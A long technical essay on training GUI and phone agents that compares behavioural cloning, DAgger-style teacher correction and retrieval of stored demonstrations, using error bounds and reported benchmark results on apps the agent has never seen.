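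A learner with a teacher can enter the bad state, query the teacher and learn the way out. A cloned learner has no recording of that state, so if there are at least $T$ actions to choose from, it has a substantial chance of never finding the exit. The worst-case loss is of order $uST/N$ with a teacher and $ST^2/N$ without one. For a 15-step task with $u = 2$, interaction improves the guarantee by a factor of 7.5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

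Apps easily satisfy the condition on the number of actions, since a screen with 30 tappable elements offers more than 15. But the proof also assumes an exit that the learner can't tell apart from the other actions. On a phone, the way out is often the back button or a cross in the corner, and a pretrained model is likely to recognise both.

The same paper shows that cloning does better when one rule covers the whole episode. Suppose the expert chooses actions by a linear rule over $d$ known features of the screen and the action, with the same weights at every step. Each demonstration then provides $T$ examples of one rule instead of one example for each of $T$ rules. The performance gap between cloning and the expert falls to order $dT/N$, up to a logarithmic factor.

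| What the learner has | Worst case if mistakes can be permanent | Worst case if a mistake costs at most $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ demonstrations, every state learned separately | $ST^2/N$ | $ST^2/N$ |
| $N$ episodes with a teacher, every state learned separately | $ST^2/N$ | $uST/N$ |
| $N$ demonstrations, one linear rule for all steps | $dT/N$ | $dT/N$ |

A GUI agent uses the same network on every screen, so in this respect it is closer to the last row than to the first, though the theorem covers only linear rules.

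### Why a single payoff at the end favours cloning

In both papers, every step can earn its own reward, so a bad episode can lose as much as $T$. GUI benchmarks give a single reward at the end. MobileGym++ Bench, from *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has 215 tasks in simulated commercial apps. It scores each task only by comparing the apps' data before and after the episode, so a failed task loses 1, however many steps the agent wasted.

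The agent's extra chance of failure can't exceed its chance of departing from the demonstrator at least once, so the quadratic bound falls to $T\epsilon$ for task success. For the lunch expense, that bound is 75%, while the actual figure is 54% if errors are independent.

Log loss, the penalty that behavioural cloning normally minimises, gives a more exact answer. The probability that the agent copies a whole episode is the product of the probabilities it gives to the demonstrated actions, averaged over the demonstrator's episodes. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum,

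$$\Pr(\text{no departure}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \ell, h_t, o_t)\right] \;\geq\; e^{-T\cdot\text{loss}(\theta)}$$

Here $\text{loss}(\theta)$ is the average penalty per step on the demonstrator's episodes, so $T\cdot\text{loss}(\theta)$ is the total for an episode. The inequality is Jensen's. The agent's extra chance of failure is at most $1 - e^{-T\cdot\text{loss}(\theta)}$.

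Log loss can distinguish between agents that have the same average error rate. For example, two agents could both have an average error rate of 0.05 on the lunch expense. The first gives every correct action a probability of 0.95, so its total log loss is 0.77. The second gives the first correct action a probability of 0.25 and never errs after that, so its total is 1.39. The formula gives their exact chances of a departure, which are 54% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

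It remains to find out how many demonstrations the agent needs. Suppose that the demonstrator follows one of $K$ deterministic candidate policies, and that training picks one that agrees with every recorded step. A policy that departs from the demonstrator in a fraction $\gamma$ of episodes has a chance of at most $(1-\gamma)^N \leq e^{-\gamma N}$ of agreeing with all $N$ demonstrations. Adding this up over the candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

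$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\leq\; R\,\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{N}$$

where $R$ is the largest cost an episode can have. For models that output probabilities, training on log loss gives the same rate up to a constant factor.

If the only reward comes at the end, $R = 1$ and the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. With 1,000 candidates, 100 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra chance of failure is at most 10%, whether the task takes five steps or fifty. If each step can add a loss of 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. DAgger's bound also grows linearly when mistakes are recoverable, but here cloning achieves that rate without a teacher's corrections.

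The horizon-independent guarantee holds only under three conditions. First, the number of candidates must not grow with the length of the task. If the learner had to choose separately among 1,000 candidates for each of 15 steps, $K$ would be $1{,}000^{15}$, and the same 10% guarantee would take more than 1,000 demonstrations. Second, the demonstrator's policy must be one of the candidates, which rules out a teacher who relies on information the agent can't see. Third, the agent's tasks must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, in the same apps.

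Even then, a teacher can't improve the rate in the worst case. If the currency screen appears only when the instruction mentions a foreign price, the learner has to wait for such an instruction, whether it copies demonstrations or asks a teacher. A teacher can save a great deal of time in apps where the agent can open that screen at any time, because the agent can go there in its first episode and ask what to do. A cloned agent has to wait until a demonstrator happens to need the screen.

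Benchmarks use a single payoff for each task, but users may consider some failures worse than others. A benchmark that checks for unwanted changes will count a payment to the wrong person as a failed task, but will score it the same as an unfinished form.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Bagnell himself later helped set out when cloning is good enough. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) divide imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited recordings, so the only remaining problem is the mismatch between the states the learner visits and those the expert visits.

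In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy. With enough data, its error falls to zero and the agent stays on the expert's path. In the hard regime, the model can't represent that policy, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits. Some error is then unavoidable, the recordings don't show how to recover from it, and only a teacher who responds to the learner's own states can keep the error from growing quadratically.

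Between them lies the "Goldilocks" regime. The model still can't match the expert, but the expert visits every state that the learner does, if only rarely. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit a state. Cloning then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi^*) + \min\left(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon\right)$$

For the lunch expense, with $u = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a ratio of $C = 3$ gives a bound of 4.5 lost steps, compared with 11.25 from the quadratic bound. The advantage is gone once $C$ reaches 7.5. Spencer and colleagues also propose a way to remove $C$ without more input from the expert. The learner runs in a simulator to find out which states it visits, and training gives more weight to the recorded examples of those states. Reweighting can't help with a state that has no recorded examples.

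Spencer and colleagues repeated common tests of imitation learning in simulated control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the clone scored 4,605 on average and the expert scored 4,487. Of the seven tasks, the clone fell furthest behind in relative terms on Ant, another simulated robot. It scored 3,353 there against the expert's 4,186, and the expert's own scores varied by about 1,000. Better optimisation and different models usually fixed the weak results that earlier papers had reported for cloning. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to show the errors that compound in real robots and cars. The results therefore support cloning only where the model can match the expert.

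In their driving example, which uses recordings of a person driving, braking at one moment almost always predicts braking at the next. A model given its previous action as input may learn to rely on it, so that braking once by mistake leads it to brake again. A GUI agent given its own action history could similarly repeat a needless swipe.

The three kinds of unseen screen fit this scheme to different degrees:

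| Unseen screen | Regime |
|---|---|
| Off-path screen, such as the stray calendar in app A | Hard if the model keeps making errors and no demonstrator ever opens the calendar; Goldilocks if some recordings pass through it; easy if the model can learn never to open it |
| New task in app A, such as deleting a taxi fare | Easy or Goldilocks if the recordings sample tasks of that kind; otherwise $C$ is infinite |
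| Any screen in app B | $C$ is infinite from the first screen, even if the agent makes no mistakes |

App B seems to fall in the hard regime, where the remedy is a teacher who answers questions in app B. Without one, neither cloning nor DAgger has a guarantee there.

The coverage argument can still extend to new apps if each app counts as one sample. Training an agent on fifty apps and testing it on another is then an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the number of apps in place of $N$. Another hundred recordings from an app already in the training set would add little information about a new app. A fixed number of recordings should therefore train a better agent if they are spread over many apps.

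### More apps or more recordings per app

Yan and colleagues tested this directly by training the same model on different sets of 2,000 recorded episodes from Android emulators, varying the number of apps the episodes came from. The narrowest set covered 15 apps. The broadest covered those 15 and 38 more, so only 39.1% of its episodes, or about 780, came from the original apps.

On AndroidWorld tasks in apps left out of training, success rose from 60.7% to 67.5%. In the 15 familiar apps, it fell only slightly, from 73.7% to 71.4%, even though the model had trained on less than half as many recordings of them. Variety helped the agent more than repetition, as the coverage view predicts. The gain is modest, though, because AndroidWorld has 116 tasks and 6.8 points on part of it amounts to fewer than eight. The experiment also had no group trained with teacher corrections, so it can't show that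 breadth works better than correction.

The full training set offers indirect evidence. It contains about 11,600 episodes by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in more than 110 real and simulated apps. Yan and colleagues kept only successful episodes and removed pointless loops and actions that changed nothing, so the data contained few examples of an agent correcting a mistake. Cloning from the episodes that used only the graphical interface still raised a 27-billion-parameter model from 67.1% to 80.8% on AndroidWorld, compared with 70.7% for Gemini. A clone can outscore its teacher because filtering removes the teacher's failed episodes.

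A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agents acted in simulated apps and received automatic rewards, added little on AndroidWorld. The larger model went from 80.8% to 79.9% and a smaller one from 73.3% to 74.0%, both within the variation between runs. On MobileGym, a benchmark closer to the training environment, the smaller model gained 2.4 points and the larger one 2.8. Rewards contain less information than a teacher's corrections, so this is a weak test of DAgger, but it shows how well cloning alone can perform.

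In *SecAgent*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead tested the effect of removing apps from the training data. They trained a three-billion-parameter agent on 121,265 annotated steps in 44 Chinese phone apps, and another version without any data from four of those apps. They scored both versions on recorded episodes, counting a task as correct only if every action was right and accepting several valid actions where they existed. The table shows the share of tasks that each version got right in the four apps.

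| App | Cloned without the four apps | Cloned with all apps | With reinforcement learning, without the four apps | With reinforcement learning, all apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rednote | 54.5% | 87.3% | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| Bilibili | 45.8% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| Baidu Maps | 41.7% | 79.2% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Pinduoduo | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

Averaged over the four apps, cloning scored 52% without their data and 82% with it. The benchmark has only 390 episodes for all 44 apps, so the figures for single apps are rough, but each of the four scored higher when its data was included. The reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded correct actions on individual steps, raised the average for the left-out apps to 68% without any data from them, although Bilibili didn't improve.

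Xie and colleagues attribute much of the 30-point gap to operations specific to one app, for which they argue general knowledge isn't enough. In Bilibili, a video app, the agent had to send a "danmaku", a comment that scrolls across the picture. In Baidu Maps, it had to find the "nearby" tab. Drift can't explain the gap, because the test used only recorded screens and the agent's mistakes didn't affect which screens it saw.

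However, the training data in *SecAgent* doesn't come from pure cloning. People recorded a first batch of tasks, and an early version of the agent attempted the rest. Annotators checked each run step by step up to the first mistake, supplied the correct action and discarded everything after it. The agent then trained again on all the data collected so far. This is close to DAgger's loop, because the agent's own runs determined which screens were labeled. But by stopping at the first mistake, the annotators left out the screens that follow a mistake, which DAgger is meant to cover. If the agent opened the calendar in app A by mistake, the data would show that it should have tapped the amount, but not how to close the calendar.

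### Three demonstrations and an unfamiliar app

Both experiments had thousands of recordings. With only three, the guarantees for cloning are too weak to be useful. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound $\log(K/\delta)/N$ is 99.9% with one candidate policy and exceeds 100% with two. The condition that the agent's tasks match the recorded ones is also hard to meet, because three recordings of a lunch expense don't show how to delete a taxi fare. App B has no demonstrations, so $N$ is zero.

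A defender of cloning can reply that $N$ should not count only the three recordings. Pretraining has taught the model what buttons, menus and forms do, so training doesn't treat all possible policies as equally likely. The bound can account for this if we give each candidate policy a weight before looking at the demonstrations, with the weights adding up to 1. If $w$ is the weight of the demonstrator's policy, and training picks the candidate with the highest weight among those that agree with the recordings, $K$ in the bound becomes $1/w$. With 50 demonstrations and $w$ at one in a million, the extra chance of failure is at most 34%. If pretraining raises $w$ to one half, the figure falls to 7%. With three demonstrations the bound still exceeds 100%, so only experiments can show whether cloning works with so few.

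The scores of untuned models are the best evidence for this reply. Before the training in *OpenMobile-2*, the two base models completed 54.3% and 67.1% of the AndroidWorld tasks. The larger one did almost as well as the tuned models did on left-out apps in the coverage experiment, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the models may too. A model this capable can already fill in a form, so the three demonstrations only have to show what is specific to app A.

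Pretraining covers some apps much better than others. The same two base models completed only 25.5% and 31.9% of the tasks in SPA-Bench, a test on physical phones, and 9.3% and 46.5% in MobileGym++ Bench. Part of the drop comes from longer and harder tasks. But cloning from the broad training set raised the larger model to 57.4% on SPA-Bench, so the demonstrations supplied something the base model lacked.

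Coverage from other apps is also limited to what apps have in common. An agent trained on forty expense trackers will tap a plus button to add an expense, which is usually correct. If the plus button in app B opens a new account, that training makes the wrong tap more likely. The agent needs information about app B itself, from a recording, a teacher or its own exploration.

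## The case for retrieval: consult the nearest demonstration

Correction and cloning both store what the demonstrations show in the model's weights, so the agent can learn about app B only through more training. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the demonstrations in a library, where the agent looks up the relevant ones as it works. If a user records the lunch expense once in app B, the agent can use that recording on the next task, and the user can delete it if it turns out to be wrong. Retrieval also works with commercial models that users cannot fine-tune. Liu and colleagues, who built LearnAct on this idea, note that Google Play alone offers 1.68 million apps, far more than any training set could cover.

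### Copying the nearest state

The simplest retrieval agent, which *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) calls Retrieve and Play, has no learned policy. At every step it finds the stored state closest to the current one and repeats the action the demonstrator took there. For Atari games, it measures closeness as the distance between the lists of numbers that a standard image network computes from the two screens.

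The researchers tried this on robot-arm tasks and Atari games that they kept out of training. The agent had 25 to 100 demonstrations of each arm task and at least 10,000 recorded states from each game. Retrieve and Play outperformed JAT, a general-purpose agent with 193 million parameters, even after the researchers fine-tuned JAT on the same demonstrations. Because the games included random disturbances, an agent couldn't succeed by replaying one recording from start to finish.

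REGENT adds a neural network, trained in 145 other environments, that takes the 19 nearest stored states and their actions as input. The closer the nearest state is, the more weight the agent gives to copying its action. REGENT did better than plain copying, but without the copied action it performed like a random agent in new environments. Both methods did poorly on two very long games and with unfamiliar robot bodies. They also had far more stored states to search than a GUI agent with three recordings of the lunch expense.

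### A bound that depends on distance

Copying works if similar states need similar actions. To make this precise, let $d(s,s')$ be the distance between two states and $\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)$ the teacher's probabilities for each action in state $s$. The Lipschitz condition is that, for some constant $L$ and all pairs of states,

$$\text{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s')\big) \;\leq\; L\,d(s,s')$$

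where TV, the total variation distance, is the lowest possible probability that an action drawn for $s$ differs from one drawn for $s'$.

Now let the agent use the teacher's probabilities from the nearest stored state, and suppose that every state it visits lies within distance $r$ of a stored one. Its error at each step is then at most $Lr$. Since this limit holds in the agent's own states, the step-by-step handover argument behind DAgger's bound applies here too:

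$$J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi^*) + uTLr$$

The loss is linear in the horizon $T$, as it is for DAgger, but no teacher has to watch the agent. The difficulty is now in keeping $L$ and $r$ small.

A small $r$ means a small error for a steering wheel, because steering can be slightly wrong. When the actions are taps and the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, TV can only be 0 or 1, so the condition requires any two states less than $1/L$ apart to have the same action. The agent then makes no mistakes if $r$ is below $1/L$, but above that the bound gives no information.

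Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for a policy that combines copying with a neural network. They pick a small, well-spread sample of the recorded states as memories. If $d$ is the distance from the current state $s$ to the nearest memory and $a'$ is the action stored there, the policy's action is

$$e^{-\lambda d}\,a' \;+\; B\left(1-e^{-\lambda d}\right)\sigma\big(f_\theta(s)\big)$$

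Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $\sigma$ keeps its output between $-1$ and $1$, and $B$ and $\lambda$ are fixed settings. At a memory, the policy repeats the stored action exactly. The network's influence grows with distance from the memory, within the limit set by the formula.

The bound uses the most isolated state, the one furthest from any memory. With $d_{\max}$ for its distance and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of actions, the policy's expected shortfall from the expert is at most

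$$\min\left\{T,\;\; T^2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,B\left(1-e^{-\lambda d_{\max}}\right)\right\}$$

For small distances, $1-e^{-\lambda d_{\max}}$ is close to $\lambda d_{\max}$, so the second term is roughly proportional to distance. The proof assumes that the expert's own policy has the form of the mixture above, which limits how quickly the expert's actions can change around a memory. Sridhar and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that "expert policies do not make sudden unbounded jumps in their actions". That is plausible for the robot hands and cars in their experiments, which have continuous actions. But the proof covers only discrete actions, where a sudden jump from one button to another is normal.

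Like the bound for cloning, this bound is quadratic in $T$ because the proof measures errors on the expert's states. A linear bound seems possible, since $d_{\max}$ covers every state. The same error limit therefore holds on the states the learner visits, and $uT$ could replace $T^2$.

REGENT's theorem is similar, with $T^2(1-e^{-\lambda d_{\max}})$ as its second term. REGENT sets $\lambda$ to 10 and scales distances to between 0 and 1. For the fifteen-step lunch expense, this term falls below the trivial limit of fifteen lost steps only if every possible state lies within 0.007 of a stored one. Limiting the loss to 1.5 steps would require them all to lie within 0.0007. With three recordings, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

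The practical results are better than the bounds. With 25 human demonstrations of a simulated robot hand turning a pen, the memory-based policy scored 3,285, compared with 1,845 for cloning and 1,982 for copying the nearest state. With 5,000 demonstrations from a trained program, it scored 3,947 and cloning scored 3,194. Stored examples helped more when there were few of them, as there are for a GUI agent in a newly demonstrated app.

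### Why screens break the condition

Suppose the expense form in app A has a switch labelled "reimbursable", and the user wants it on. The agent should tap the switch if it is off and press "save" if it is already on. Screenshots of the two states differ only in one small patch of colour, so they might be 0.01 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz condition then requires $L$ to be at least 100, and the guarantee applies only if every screen the agent reaches lies within 0.01 of a stored one. An agent that copies the nearest demonstration could easily match the wrong screen and turn the setting off.

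*See, Think, Act* (2025), a study of such switches, lists three things an agent must do: read the current state, infer the desired one and decide whether to tap. Reading the current state is hard because the visual cue is so small, so some earlier systems had a separate program, a second model or a person supply the state as a label. A retrieval agent could include that label in its distance measure, which would separate the two screens as long as the label was correct.

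The opposite problem is that screens needing the same action can look quite different. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, give the example of a shopping cart, where adding an item changes the list, the prices and the counters but leaves the user on the same page. They compared several ways of deciding whether two screenshots show the same page, using human labels as the answer key. Methods based on overall appearance got worse as the collection grew:

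| What the method compares | 98 screenshots | 238 screenshots | 463 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text on the screen | 90.5% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| Whole-screen appearance | 92.3% | 80.4% | 65.2% |
| All icons | 95.7% | 90.6% | 75.4% |
| Elements in stable regions, such as the top and bottom bars | 99.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The last method, Fan and colleagues' own, handles the cart well because it ignores the part of the page that changes. That part also contains the "reimbursable" switch, so the form with the switch on and the form with it off could be at distance zero under this measure, in which case no value of $L$ satisfies the condition. Ignoring content reduces $r$ by bringing the agent's screens closer to the stored ones, but it can also hide the detail that determines the right action.

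In app B, $r$ has no known upper bound because it is a maximum over screens that nobody has listed. Even a small $r$ wouldn't be enough if all the stored demonstrations came from app A, because the condition applies to a single teacher policy, and identical screens in two apps can need different actions. REGENT avoids this problem by assuming a few expert demonstrations from the new environment.

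### LearnAct: reading a demonstration instead of copying it

A language model can compare the demonstration with the current screen and detect that the switch is already on, so it doesn't have to repeat the stored action. LearnAct relies on this ability and has three parts.

The first, DemoParser, turns a recording into text. For each action, a vision-language model receives the screenshots taken before and after it and writes a sentence naming the screen, the action and its purpose. A tap at certain coordinates in app A might become "On Expense Form, click the amount field, to enter the price". The sentence can also include information needed later, such as a price seen on an earlier page.

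KnowSeeker then converts the user's instruction and the instruction for each recorded task into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selects the recordings whose instructions match the user's most closely. ActExecutor gives the model these demonstrations along with the user's instruction, the current screenshot and the model's previous actions, and the model picks the next action.

Liu and colleagues first tested LearnAct on 251 recorded tasks in nine apps. The step accuracy of Gemini-1.5-Pro, a general model from Google, rose from 19.3% to 51.7% with one demonstration and 57.7% with three. UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model built for GUI work, rose from 77.5% to 82.8% with one demonstration and did not improve further with more. The researchers had fine-tuned UI-TARS on recordings from 44 other apps, so only the Gemini result shows the effect of retrieval without retraining.

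Gemini's low starting point explains part of its large gain. Without a demonstration, it chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a swipe, about two-thirds of the time. It mostly failed on the details, such as where to tap. The demonstrations include the recorded coordinates, so they may have helped just by showing how to write a position on the screen. Randomly chosen demonstrations support this reading, because they still raised accuracy to 41.6%, which accounts for about 22 of the 32 points gained.

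Similarity between the demonstration and the task had a modest effect. The researchers divided the tasks by how closely their screens and actions matched those of the demonstration. With one demonstration, step accuracy rose by these amounts:

| Screens | Actions | Tasks | Gemini-1.5-Pro | UI-TARS-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More similar | More similar | 37 | 35.6 points | 6.6 points |
| More similar | Less similar | 49 | 33.2 points | 6.4 points |
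| Less similar | More similar | 56 | 30.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Less similar | Less similar | 109 | 29.3 points | 2.8 points |

An agent that copied the nearest screen should do badly in the second row, where the screens match but the actions don't. Both models gained nearly as much there as in the first row, which suggests they used the demonstrations as background information and still worked out the action themselves. With three demonstrations, UI-TARS gained 13.9 points when both screens and actions were similar, but that group had only ten tasks.

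In live tests on 101 AndroidWorld tasks, one demonstration raised task success from 18.1% to 32.8% for UI-TARS and from 9.9% to 21.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, another small model. Liu and colleagues left LearnAct with Gemini out of these tests because it had completed few tasks in preliminary trials, despite its higher step accuracy. Tasks in the recorded test average nearly 14 steps. If errors were independent, an agent with 51.7% step accuracy would complete a task that long without a mistake about once in 9,000 attempts.

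These scores are from 2025. The untuned models that Yan and colleagues started from in 2026 already completed more than half of the AndroidWorld tasks, so a newer model may have less to gain. The live test also favoured retrieval. The researchers had recorded a person doing each of the 101 tasks, so the agent could often have retrieved a recording of the same task it was attempting, perhaps with a different name or date.

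Liu and colleagues took the demonstrations from the same app as the task because they expect people to record the apps they use most. LearnAct can therefore help in an app that was absent from the model's training, if someone first records a demonstration in that app. Its results don't show whether a demonstration from one app would help in another.

KnowSeeker also runs only once, before the first action, and it compares instructions rather than screens. If the agent opens the stray calendar in app A, its prompt still contains the same lunch demonstration, because the drift doesn't trigger a new lookup. The model may still return to the form on its own. The distance bound doesn't apply, since it assumes a new lookup in every state.

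### Lookups that follow the screen

Later systems update the guidance as the agent works. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a method that cuts tutorial videos into short sequences of actions, each labelled with its objective. At every step, the agent selects the sequence most useful for its next decision. *UI-Mate* (2026) keeps a single demonstration but shows the agent only the part that fits its current situation. It infers the agent's progress from the current screen, so an extra tap doesn't put the agent a step out of sync with the recording. The demonstration is only a suggestion, which the agent should ignore when it conflicts with the screen.

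In app A, this lookup would let the agent resume the demonstration at the right place after closing the calendar. It might not help the agent close the calendar, because the stored demonstrations never show it and the nearest stored screen could be misleading. Cloning has the same gap, but retrieval can fill it with one new recording and no training run.

### When nobody has demonstrated the app

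Official tutorials could supply what is missing for app B. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a library for six scientific applications. A model first extracts two kinds of entry from the tutorials. "Skills" are procedures with a goal, preconditions, adjustable inputs and an expected effect, and "Knowledge Cards" explain concepts and how the software behaves.

Tutorials often leave out steps that their authors thought obvious, so the system tries each procedure in the real application, up to three times. A vision-language model checks whether the expected effect occurred, and procedures that fail don't enter the library. The system then looks for operations that could come before, after or in place of the ones that worked, and tests these too. The library grew from 467 verified skills to 997. Other systems, such as CoAdapt-GUI and UI-Mem, build their memory from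 the agent's own attempts in the new app.

On 169 tasks, the finished library raised average success by 19.45 percentage points across three models, with no change to their weights. GPT-5.5 gained the most, going from 19.9% to 48.2%. Fu and colleagues also tested it with parts of the library:

| What GPT-5.5 could look up | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9% |
| Knowledge Cards only | 32.4% |
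| Cards and untested procedures from the tutorials | 25.9% |
| Cards and tutorial procedures that had passed the test | 29.9% |
| Cards, tested procedures and skills found by exploration | 48.2% |

Adding untested procedures to the cards made the agent complete fewer tasks. In GRASS GIS, a mapping program, it completed 12.7% of tasks with no help, 31.4% with cards alone and 6.9% with cards and untested procedures. The agent can take at most two procedures and one card per task, so a plausible but faulty procedure may have misled it or caused it to skip a useful card. A retrieval agent therefore needs some way to check what it retrieves.

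Testing and exploration in the applications accounted for 16 to 22 points of the 28-point gain, depending on whether the comparison starts from the cards alone or from the cards with untested procedures. This weakens the idea that retrieval can replace interaction. The model's weights stay fixed, but the system still has to operate the new app before the agent's first real task. Building this library took an estimated 123 million tokens of model input and output. As in LearnAct, the agent uses the task instruction to select its material, so the selection doesn't change with the screen.

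In Lean 4, a system for writing computer-checked proofs, exploration raised success only from 3.8% to 7.7%, perhaps because the difficulty lay more in the mathematics than in the interface. ScaleCUA, a nine-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning, averages 55.2% on the same six applications under its own test protocol. It scores higher than GPT-5.5 with the library on three of them and lower on the other three, so neither retrieval nor training is clearly better.

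### Retrieval against fine-tuning on the same data

Fan and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. Their system explores phone apps automatically, maps which actions lead from one screen to another, and plans long tasks as routes through the map. This produced 3,237 training episodes and 419 test episodes, with no app in both sets. They then gave Qwen3-VL, a model with four billion parameters, retrieved examples, fine-tuning or both. The table gives the share of test steps it got right:

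| Setting | Without retrieved examples | With retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.6% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Fine-tuning added 14.7 points, while retrieval added 1.8 without fine-tuning and only 0.7 after it. Fan and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had already learned some of what the examples show. The examples appear to have come from the training episodes, and so from other apps, which would explain why they helped less than LearnAct's same-app demonstrations. Those raised even the specialised UI-TARS by 5.3 points.

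Retrieval seems to have had little to add in this test because the agent received a written description of each step. It chose the right type of action 93% of the time before any help, and most of its errors were in finding the right element on a crowded screen. A demonstration from another app can't show where that element is. Such a demonstration might be more useful to an agent that has only the overall instruction and must work out the steps itself.

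## How much of the failure in a new app comes from drift?

Suppose an agent trained on app A fails to record a lunch expense in app B. It may have understood app B well enough but tapped one wrong field and then reached screens it couldn't handle. That would be drift, the problem DAgger addresses. Or it may have misread app B from the first screen and mistaken the new-account button for the new-expense button. In that case it mainly lacks information about app B, which broader demonstrations or a recording from app B might supply. The case for DAgger-style correction is stronger if drift causes a larger share of the failures.

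### A model with two numbers

Let $e$ be the probability that the agent makes a mistake on a screen of the correct path, and $r$ the probability that it gets back to that screen after a mistake. If it doesn't get back, the task fails. Write $p$ for the chance that the agent eventually gets past a given step. It either acts correctly at once, or errs, returns and faces the same step again, so

$$p = (1-e) + e\,r\,p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1-e}{1-er}$$

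A 15-step task then succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1-e}{1-er}\right)^{15}$$

The lunch expense in app A has had an error rate of 0.05 so far. A rate of 0.15 can stand for a new app:

| Error rate on the correct path | Agent never recovers ($r=0$) | Agent recovers half the time ($r=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| $e=0.05$ | 46% | 68% |
| $e=0.15$ | 9% | 28% |

In this model, every failure needs both a mistake and a failed recovery, so an agent that never makes mistakes ($e=0$) or always recovers from them ($r=1$) never fails. The failures in a single app therefore can't meaningfully be divided into a share for mistakes and a share for drift. Researchers can instead ask whether $e$ or $r$ gets worse when the app changes, and by how much.

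Correction in app A mainly raises $r$, because it adds labels for the stray calendar and other off-path screens. It may also lower $e$ a little, since DAgger's teacher labels the screens on the correct path too. A new app mainly raises $e$, because even the screens on the correct path are unfamiliar. At $e=0.15$, the agent would have to recover from 70% of its mistakes to match the 46% it reaches in app A without recovering, and from 85% to match the 68%.

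Still, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.5 adds about 20 percentage points to the success rate in either app, so a recovery skill learned in app A would help in app B if it carried over. It may not carry over fully, because the agent may not know how to cancel a form in app B. If $r$ fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in app B, the success rate there would be 15% instead of 28%.

### What the model leaves out

With $e$ and $r$ fixed, a task twice as long has the square of the original chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes the same rule for AI agents in general. Under this rule, each agent has a "half-life", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Later analyses found that the failure rate seems to decline as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even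 if no agent improves during a task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain.

Averaging over different apps causes a similar problem. Suppose the error rate is 0.01 in half of the new apps and 0.29 in the other half, for an average of 0.15. Without recovery, the average success rate is 43%, but it would be 9% if every app had an error rate of 0.15. An average success rate over many apps is therefore a poor guide to the average error rate.

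Recovery also takes actions. At $e=0.15$, an agent that always recovered would make about 2.6 mistakes over a 15-step task. If each mistake added two actions, as the stray calendar does, the agent would need about 20 actions. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 15, so an agent could not have finished a 15-step task if it made even one mistake.

A single $r$ also covers both the calendar, which the agent can close, and the payment, which it can't undo. Other mistakes are reversible only for a while. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first outward sign of failure typically appeared around step 16.

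Finally, the agent can leave the path without making a mistake, and it may still fail after returning to the right screen. *AndroidReality* (2026) tested phone agents with pop-ups and notifications. With these interruptions, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completed 43.1% of tasks, 24.6 percentage points fewer than without them. In some failed runs, the agent recognised the pop-up as irrelevant and closed it, but then resumed with the wrong part of the task, started over or stopped as if it had finished.

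### What agents do after a mistake

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark that measures recovery from mistakes that agents really make. They started with about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Human experts found the action that caused each failure, sorted it into one of 11 types and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes.

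To set up a test case, a program restores the computer's starting state, replays the corrected steps, makes the mistake and continues the failed run for 0, 1, 3 or 5 more steps. The agent under test then takes over, with the earlier steps in its history, and tries to finish the task. It has 50 steps in total, including the replayed ones. The benchmark has 1,216 cases, and each score is an average over three runs. The last column shows how often the agent noticed that something had gone wrong:

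| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

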